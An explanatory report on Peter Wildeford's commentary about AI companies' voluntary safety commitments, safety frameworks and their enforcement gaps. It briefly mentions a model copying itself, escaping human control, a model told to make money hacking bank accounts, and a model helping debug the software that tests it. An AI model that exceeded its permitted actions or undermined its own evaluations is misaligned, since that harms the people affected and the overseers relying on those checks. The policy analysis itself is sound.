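# Peter Wildeford on AI companies' safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

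## Who Peter Wildeford is, and what the companies promised

Peter Wildeford is a forecaster and AI policy analyst in Washington, D.C. He spent five years as a data scientist and software engineer and later co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, where he was Chief Advisory Executive and then Chief Strategy Officer, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. He is now Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, according to *Peter Wildeford*, his profile on the site of MATS, a fellowship program where he mentors researchers. The AI Policy Institute, which shares a founder with the network, describes the network as an advocacy and lobbying non-profit, so he comments on AI policy while working for a group that lobbies on it. He ranks in the top 20 on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions.

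Most of his longer commentary is in The Power Law, a Substack newsletter. Reletter counted 61 issues in early 2026, all free to read. The IAPS researchers Oscar Delaney and Erich Grunewald co-wrote some of them, and Grunewald wrote a guest post alone. Wildeford also posts on social media and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he lists geopolitics and elections as his forecasting specialties, and he has spoken to TIME, Politico, TechCrunch and other outlets. The newsletter is the fullest record of his views. His social media posts are scattered and easy to delete, and press quotations include only the sentence or two a reporter chose, so the record is thinner on some companies and promises than on others.

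The companies made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make or keep. They made two large sets jointly, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Several companies have also written safety frameworks, which are their own policies for testing for and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. In his February 2025 essay *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford described all of these as steps that can lead to binding law.

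### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September. The September text is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*.

On testing, the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking or probing a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. For every major public release the companies would draw on independent experts and give "significant attention" to a list of dangers, where relevant to the model:

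- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- bias and discrimination

The companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". They now call this kind of report a model card or system card. Each report should include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

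The other commitments were to share information on risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, prioritize research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The words "within scope" limit any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models more powerful overall than the most advanced one the company already has. A company that released a cheaper, slightly less capable model therefore did not have to report on it, however widely people used it. The White House also did not define "major" or "significant".

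The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House described them as a way to advance "a generative AI legal and policy regime", but it set no date for the regulation and made no arrangements to check on companies in the meantime or to deal with any that stopped complying.

### How a safety framework works

The White House commitments oblige a company to test a model and report on it, but they leave open what the company should do if the results are alarming. A safety framework is an attempt to decide that in advance. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous (a capability threshold) and chooses a test for it. It then lists the safeguards it must have in place once a model crosses the threshold and states what it will do if they are not ready.

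Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its best model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to replicate itself.

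Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvements in technique. It designed the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If Anthropic tests a model just below the warning point and finds nothing, the next test comes at just under four times the warning point, before the model reaches the dangerous level at six times. The remaining gap gives staff time to run the tests while training continues. This works only if the tests detect what they are meant to detect, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

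Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would harden its security so that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying the model, even internally, the company would have world-class experts attack it, which it expected to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. The model would pass only if the experts failed to extract information that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse.

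If the security was not ready when a test gave a warning, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the warning proved overcautious, it could resume after writing new tests. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and its executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the UK government, the company called this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

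Anthropic kept the power to change the terms. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body Anthropic set up, provided the company published the change before acting on it. The company also envisioned loosening the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It had not yet written the safeguards for ASL-4, and said when it announced the policy that they might depend on unsolved research problems. Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy in a version dated February 24, 2026, according to a copy of its updates page on the Longterm Wiki.

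OpenAI published a trial version of its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* compares it with Anthropic's policy. OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It scored each model in each category before and after applying safeguards. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and would develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. A model counted as "high" on CBRN threats if, among other things, it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create one.

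Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In that first version, it promised to write a response plan once a model showed warning signs, whereas Anthropic had specified its ASL-3 safeguards beforehand.

The Federation of American Scientists judged the Anthropic and OpenAI policies better than nothing and worth encouraging, and saw Anthropic's promise to pause as a costly signal that the company was serious. Its main complaint was that the policies were vague, since reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a "substantial" increase in risk or "meaningfully" improved help. Safeguards cost money, and the company that pays for them also decides whether a model has reached the threshold that requires them.

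### The IAPS comparison with UK guidance

IAPS identified a similar problem and proposed a more specific solution. Its paper *Responsible Scaling* compares Anthropic's first RSP with the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's guidance on "responsible capability scaling", the department's term for safeguards that tighten as models grow more capable. Wildeford co-founded IAPS, but the paper is not evidence of his own view of the RSP.

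IAPS's main recommendation was that Anthropic and other companies define verifiable risk thresholds, based on the risks to society that other industries tolerate. In the literature IAPS reviewed on accidents that kill 1,000 or more people, the maximum tolerable frequency ranged from one accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. The frequency that regulators and experts considered "broadly acceptable" was generally a hundred times lower, or one accident in a million years to one in a trillion years. IAPS tentatively suggested placing the ASL-4 threshold in the "maximum" range and the ASL-3 threshold in the "broadly acceptable" range. It thought Anthropic's existing thresholds probably allowed more risk than that.

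IAPS also wanted companies to state the absolute amount of risk that a model adds, whereas Anthropic had measured the increase relative to a baseline. Doubling a risk matters far more if it starts at one in a hundred than at one in a billion, so a company that promises to act on a "substantial increase" has not disclosed how much risk it is prepared to accept.

In its own review, the Federation of American Scientists also wanted companies to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, but it noted that no standard scientific method existed for measuring the chance of an AI catastrophe. It worried, too, that companies might follow checklists that soon went out of date instead of using judgment. A red-teaming exercise can show that experts failed to get dangerous instructions out of a model in a given number of hours. Turning that result into a yearly probability of mass death takes many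 further assumptions about how many people would try and how many would succeed. IAPS said a government body or an industry association should eventually develop a standard method, so that companies would not each invent their own.

IAPS also asked companies to set separate thresholds for separate dangers, such as biological and cyber misuse, and to specify when they would alert the authorities. It read the RSP as mentioning communication with governments only in connection with the rogue-actor emergency. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards also included a promise to work with law enforcement or national security authorities in the most serious cases of misuse, but the company had not tied this contact to a model crossing a threshold. Finally, IAPS asked for outside scrutiny of both the testing methods and the individual results, by ASL-3 at the latest.

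### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 safety frameworks went from being the practice of a few companies to something that 16 had promised. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories:

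- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- China: Zhipu.ai

Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies also reaffirmed, almost item by item, the practices in the White House commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text.

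The companies agreed to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system", and to do so before and during training "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the eight numbered paragraphs. They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. According to a note, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which comes close to the verifiability that IAPS wanted, though without any numbers. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The White House commitments include no such promise. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and may change its approach later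 if it publishes its reasons.

The companies agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their promises, except where the information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share more detail privately with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to their frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by explaining that no outsider takes part.

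Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments include a penalty for companies that break them, and no one is assigned to decide whether a company has done so. Under the Seoul commitments, accountability is a matter of internal governance, and the companies agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources within their own organizations. Some who welcomed the agreement considered it incomplete for this reason. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in a statement the UK government published with the announcement that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the agreement. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called it a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

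There was already some reason for doubt. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. The British technology department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones.

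A promise without a penalty can still create legal trouble for the company that makes it. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that any commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

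## The February 2025 essay for and against voluntary commitments

Wildeford wrote *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks by that summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had released theirs, Google DeepMind had updated its Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI had reported on its progress. Wildeford thought this activity suggested that the industry took its promises seriously, and he applauded the companies for it. He then gave five arguments for voluntary commitments and four against relying on them.

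### Existing law and the Biden robocall

Wildeford began by pointing out that a crime committed with AI is still a crime. In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November. According to Wildeford, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts robocalls that use prerecorded voices, was enough to fine the political consultant behind the calls $6 million and the phone company $1 million. Anyone who used AI to make a bioweapon or mount a cyberattack would likewise be liable under laws written without AI in mind.

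Wildeford cited the wrong statute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the consultant, Steve Kramer, under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, because he had made the calls appear to come from an organizer of the campaign to write in Biden's name (FCC, *Forfeiture Order*, 2024). The lawyer Dori (2024) pointed out in *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* that the agency had not accused either Kramer or the phone company, Lingo Telecom, of violating the 1991 act. Lingo's $1 million was a settlement over rules for authenticating caller IDs. Wildeford's broader argument still holds, since the 2009 act was not written for voice cloning either, though a caller who displayed his own number would not have violated it.

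Wildeford conceded that enforcing such laws was "another matter", and the rest of the Kramer case supports his point. A jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). That November, a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters. The plaintiffs had sued partly under the 1991 act, according to CyberScoop's *Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won't 'get anywhere'*. Kramer said he would not pay and has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

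The case is also only loosely comparable to AI companies' promises, because Kramer misused a tool, while safety frameworks cover what a tool's maker does before anyone misuses it. The FCC found that an acquaintance of Kramer's made the recording for $150 with software from the company ElevenLabs. Fining Kramer did not determine what safeguards ElevenLabs should have had.

### Early rules and the aviation precedent

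Wildeford's second argument was that good rules are hard to write before anyone understands the harm. He thought regulators were delaying driverless cars by holding them to very high standards, even though the cars were probably already safer than human drivers. His main cautionary example was the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their projects. Full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years, he wrote, and lawsuits add further delay, so a law meant to protect the environment has held up clean energy. If companies try a practice voluntarily, lawmakers can find out whether it works before they require it.

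NEPA is evidence that a well-meant procedure can become very expensive. It is weaker evidence for waiting to legislate, because the costs Wildeford described come from long reviews and litigation, which a law based on years of voluntary practice could also produce.

He then argued that voluntary commitments are a normal stage in regulation. In his account, airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations, and those practices later became the basis for Federal Aviation Administration rules. He expected AI to follow the same path. Companies first write internal policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and then agree on broad goals with governments, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. Practices that prove workable become industry best practice. If too few companies follow them, or if they are insufficient, governments write them into law and may add to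 them.

Wildeford did not name an airline standard that became a rule, and the law treated early aviation more harshly than his summary suggests. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reports that courts considered early aviation so dangerous that operators could be liable for damage even if they had taken every reasonable care. Early airlines therefore developed their practices under a greater threat of liability than AI companies now face.

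Railroads fit his pattern better. Hurwitz and Lu describe how the Master Car Builders' Association, a trade group, developed standards for couplers, brakes and signaling that federal law had incorporated by the early twentieth century. Standards for cars took longer; manufacturers argued that seatbelts and airbags were impractical or unnecessary, and a consensus formed only after decades of use. In both industries, crashes exposed weaknesses, lawsuits made them public, and companies then wrote down better practices. The history supports Wildeford's claim that voluntary standards often come before law, but it does not show that such standards become law without many injuries first.

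### How far common practice binds a court

Voluntary commitments may have legal force even without legislation. A person harmed by a company's carelessness can sue for negligence, and the court must decide whether the company took reasonable care. Wildeford argued that courts often decide this by looking at what similar companies do. Once a safety practice is common and experts generally endorse it, a company that skips it is exposed to liability, even if it never committed to it.

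He relied on van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, who give three examples of conduct that could make a developer liable:

- Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines.
- A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
- A company releases a model without reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

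The paper supports Wildeford on the central point. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as "strongly probative of negligence". But its authors are more cautious about what lawsuits can achieve. They give tort law, which covers such suits, a "subsidiary" role and would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular model, cases can take years, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. Tort law is also built around physical injury and property damage, so it is poorly suited to election interference, the harm in Wildeford's robocall example.

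Industry custom does not bind a court, whether or not a company followed it. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radios missed a storm warning. Carrying a radio was not yet the custom, but Judge Learned Hand found the owners negligent because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Hurwitz and Lu similarly found, in a fairly small sample of reported technology cases, that following a standard almost never settled a case and breaking one was rarely enough by itself. Judges admitted companies' internal policies as evidence of what reasonable care required, but did not treat them as the legal test. A plaintiff who argues that a company took on a legal duty by announcing a policy must usually show that someone relied on the policy or that it increased the risk.

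A safety framework is therefore useful to a plaintiff mainly as evidence that a precaution was feasible and that the company knew about the danger. Specific promises are more useful, because a jury can more easily judge whether a company tested a model every three months than whether it assessed risks "as appropriate". This gives a company worried about lawsuits a reason to keep its promises vague.

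Ketan Ramakrishnan, whose work Wildeford cited, has since described a related problem. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, which society depends on them to do. He concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and that regulation in advance is urgently needed. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees about the priority and wants liability at the center of AI policy. On either view, Wildeford was right that liability gives companies some reason to adopt common precautions before any AI statute exists, but his source does not support treating liability as a substitute for a statute.

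### Reputation and Google's dropped pledge

Wildeford's last favorable argument was that a public promise puts a company's reputation at stake. If the company backslides, the public may be outraged and the government may step in, so the promise can be more than a "fig leaf". He added that this depends on governments and people paying attention. There is some evidence that companies care about their reputations. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work in which the reputational damage from a lawsuit deterred companies more than the money they stood to lose. But a lawsuit brings documents and testimony into the open, while a broken voluntary commitment can only damage a company's reputation if someone notices it.

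Google provided the counterexample on February 4, 2025, days before the summit, when it removed the exclusions on certain uses of AI from its principles. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that Google had adopted those exclusions after its employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Defense Department contract, which it did not renew. Wildeford saw the removal as the end of a longer, gradual change. In 2021 Google had taken on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and employees who protested against it lost their jobs.

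Wildeford described Google's original promise as one not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The surveillance promise was narrower than that. Google had ruled out only technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). The new principles instead promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that Google, when asked about the change, pointed to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

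Wildeford allowed that the reversal might have been justified, in which case it would show the value of flexible promises. He complained that companies make bold commitments while the public is watching and quietly drop them later, with few or no immediate repercussions. Google's pledge was about who may use AI and for what, so the reversal is not direct evidence of whether companies will keep their promises to test models. It does show how easily a company can withdraw a promise it made under pressure from its own staff.

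### Competition as a prisoner's dilemma

Companies may also break promises that they would prefer everyone to keep. Wildeford called this a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if neither does. If all companies maintain strong safety practices, they share the benefits of lower risk and public trust. But a company that cuts corners alone moves faster, spends less and may take the market, which pressures the rest to follow.

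Wildeford gave no numbers, and the table below is an illustration rather than his own work. Companies A and B each decide whether to keep or drop a costly safety practice. Each pair of numbers shows A's payoff, then B's, in arbitrary units. The penalty applies to any company that drops the practice.

| Choices | No penalty | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
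| A keeps, B drops | 0, 5 | 0, 3.5 | 0, 2 |
| A drops, B keeps | 5, 0 | 3.5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both drop | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Without a penalty, A should drop the practice whatever B does. Dropping it gets A 5 instead of 4 if B keeps it, and 2 instead of 0 if B drops it. B faces the same choice, so both drop the practice and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both kept it.

With a penalty of 3, A instead does better by keeping the practice whatever B does (4 against 2 if B keeps it, 0 against −1 if B drops it). With a penalty of 1.5, A should keep the practice only if it trusts B to keep it too (4 against 3.5). If A expects B to drop the practice, A should drop it as well (0.5 against 0).

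Deterrence depends on the penalty a company expects. A fine of 6 with a one-in-four chance of detection amounts to an expected penalty of 1.5, and doubling the chance of detection raises it to 3. Public anger can also serve as the penalty, which is why Wildeford's argument about reputation depends heavily on someone watching for violations.

In reality, more than two companies face this choice, and they face it repeatedly. Repetition can help, because a company that expects its rivals to retaliate if it breaks its word has a reason to keep it, provided they can see what it does. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an AI race in which companies choose whether to make a commitment but face sanctions if they break it. Such commitments produced socially beneficial outcomes in all the short-term races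 modeled. This supports voluntary commitments backed by sanctions, but the White House and Seoul commitments have none. Wildeford reached a similar view by comparing AI with labor law. He argued that governments stop employers from competing by treating workers worse, and that AI safety may need outside enforcement for the same reason.

### No second try, and little time

The route from practice to law depends on society surviving its mistakes and learning from them. Wildeford gave the example of the 1911 Austin Dam collapse, which killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. He wrote that if the dam had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to pass the law. Citing the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review by about 100 experts, he wrote that future AI could attack critical infrastructure, enable new bioweapons or escape human control.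 Dams also show signs of stress before they fail, but he doubted that there would be warning signs in time to contain a powerful AI system.

This argument also weakens two of his arguments for voluntary commitments. Railroad and car standards improved because accidents revealed what was wrong, and a negligence suit cannot begin until someone has been hurt. Neither mechanism would help much if the first failure left no chance to correct it. The argument's weight depends on how likely such a failure is, which Wildeford did not estimate, and on whether smaller accidents would come first.

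It is also in tension with his warning about premature rules. Waiting for evidence is sensible if the worst outcome is a bad accident, but reckless if it is irreversible. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a partial solution. People who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on which safeguards a company would need if a model acquired a particular capability. Safety frameworks already use this if-then form, and a law could too.

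Wildeford's final worry was the speed of AI progress. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI often goes from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. He cited Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who argued that AI systems could surpass humans across many domains within a few years and that governments were not prepared. Wildeford inferred that governments might have to impose stronger guardrails earlier than usual and risk getting some trade-offs wrong.

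### Could the pledges do harm?

A reader who replied to the essay thought it had left out the danger that voluntary commitments might give people a false sense of safety. With a technology this fast and risky, the reader thought, even a brief one could make the commitments worse than useless. Wildeford had used the term "safety washing", but the harm he discussed under it was companies breaking their commitments. The reader's objection applies even to a company that keeps every promise, if the promises are weak and legislators think they are sufficient.

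Others had raised similar concerns. When the first White House commitments came out in 2023, the research organization GovAI wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it remained to be seen whether they would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". A 2023 commentary published by OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and finance, complained that supporters of policies like Anthropic's had not made the policies' limits clear enough to policymakers. After the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, titled an issue of its newsletter *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*.

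The mechanism is plausible, but these are warnings, not measurements. Good evidence would be a legislature that dropped or weakened a bill because companies had already made promises. Wildeford also stressed an opposite effect, that a published promise gives critics a standard to hold the company to. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone checks that companies keep their promises.

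### Wildeford's conclusion

Wildeford asked how best to use voluntary commitments, without calling them good or bad. He wanted people to "applaud and support" them as a first step that shows where companies stand and gives others a basis to push for more. He wrote that "we also shouldn't rush to regulate, especially if we don't understand", and that the free market is generally good at taking safety into account. But he thought national security was at stake and insisted that the commitments be "a beginning rather than an end".

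He expected binding rules to be needed, though he said so more firmly in some places than in others. In the subtitle he wrote that stronger measures "will soon be necessary", while in the passage on competition he wrote that commitments "likely need to evolve into binding regulations". In the meantime he wanted governments to build the technical expertise to evaluate AI risks and be ready to step in, and civil society and the public to keep up the pressure. He did not propose a particular law, a date, or a test for deciding when the voluntary stage had gone on long enough.

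## Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026: promises tested in practice

About six weeks after the Paris summit, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card. A year later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Wildeford criticized both companies. The two cases test his argument that public promises have value as long as people are watching.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

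Google disclosed its safety work in stages:

- Late March 2025: Google opened the model to the public as a "preview", with no model card.
- April 2: A spokesperson told Fortune that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming".
- Mid-April: Google published a six-page model card.
- Late June: Google published a longer report.

Wildeford discussed Google's Gemini 2.5 safety report with TechCrunch, according to IAPS's *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) summarizes his criticism that the report contained minimal information, came weeks too late, and left no way to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. He and Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, also noted that the report did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Readers therefore could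 not tell whether Google had compared the model with the framework's thresholds. Woodside added that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

Critics accused Google of breaking three sets of promises, which Nolan and Kahn (2025) describe in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The White House commitments required Google to publish a report for every significant new public release within their scope, which almost certainly included Gemini 2.5 Pro. A voluntary G7 code of conduct from October 2023 required it to report its systems' capabilities and limitations publicly. In Seoul, it promised to be open about how it carried out its commitments and about any part outsiders played in assessing its models. Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes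 had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate". Google said it had tested the model before release and would publish a full safety report once per model family, when the final version was ready. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the thin model card could mean either that Google had released the model before it finished testing, or that it had finished and now withheld results until a model left preview. Waiting until then would still leave many people using a model without a full report, since Google was offering this one widely to American college students. Bankston also worried that one report per family would miss versions that Google had retrained for special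 purposes such as coding, because these versions can behave quite differently from the original.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested its models. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

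Google's best defense is the wording of the promises. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for reporting, so a company that publishes three months late has still reported. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment, but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". On a literal reading, Google may not have broken any promise by publishing its report late or giving the British institute late access. But this wording is a weakness in the promises themselves, because a company can hardly ever be caught breaking a commitment to report that has no deadline. Google would find it harder to defend itself on the clause about outside testers, because journalists asked it directly in April who had tested the model and it did not tell them.

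Some defenders also pointed out that other companies did worse. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. OpenAI released its Deep Research model weeks before the system card, and it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models were stronger. This suggests that Google had little to fear from comparison with its rivals, which is the competitive pressure Wildeford had described in February, but it doesn't affect whether Google kept its word.

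OpenAI made allowance for that pressure in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. It dropped persuasion from the risks it tests for before release and, according to Kahn and Nolan, said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the limits of Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed far more than Google, and its critics relied on those disclosures. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If so, its policy required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case showing how the company had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own.

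Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined in *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 2*. Eleven thought the model probably couldn't replace such a researcher, even after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Three thought it likely could by then, and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that each had either judged an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, so its final count was zero out of 16. Mowshowitz suspected that the follow-up had reminded people which answer the company needed. He also objected that employees were judging whether replacement was more likely than not, whereas ruling out a danger requires showing that it is improbable.

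Outside testers could not fill the gap. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early version of the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have enough time to make a formal assessment.

Wildeford responded in social media posts that Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 1*. He was struck that Anthropic, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic itself had pointed out the risks of doing this. He called for harder cybersecurity tests and for independent evaluators "with real authority", some of them cleared to see classified intelligence on biological threats. He approved of Anthropic working with outside testers and disclosing how long they had, but thought they had too little time.

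Wildeford gave Anthropic credit for publishing details that most companies would not, but wrote that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". He concluded that Anthropic was telling the public that its voluntary system was "no longer fit for purpose".

Wildeford, not Anthropic, concluded that voluntary governance had failed. Anthropic had acknowledged a "gray zone" in which it could not cleanly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and it expected models in the near future to cross it. The posts also do not show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. Mowshowitz thought the release was probably fine, and the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who agreed that Anthropic's justification was "flimsy", did not expect the model to cause harm. They all saw a risk that Anthropic's procedure might not work for a model that really was dangerous. A year earlier, Wildeford had not said how anyone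 would know when the voluntary stage had gone on long enough. His later posts suggest that it has gone on too long once a company can no longer tell whether it has reached its own thresholds.

### What version 3.0 of the RSP changed

Until February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy that day. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

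Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three main parts in place of the old thresholds and pauses:

- recommendations for safety measures that the whole industry should adopt
- a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists Anthropic's own goals, some with dates
- Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and updates its analysis when it releases a significant new model. It must also update the analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses only internally makes an update necessary. The first report was 104 pages long. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. But no finding in a Risk Report automatically stops a release. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that it adds little to the danger competitors already pose, its board and the Long-Term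 Benefit Trust must approve the report.

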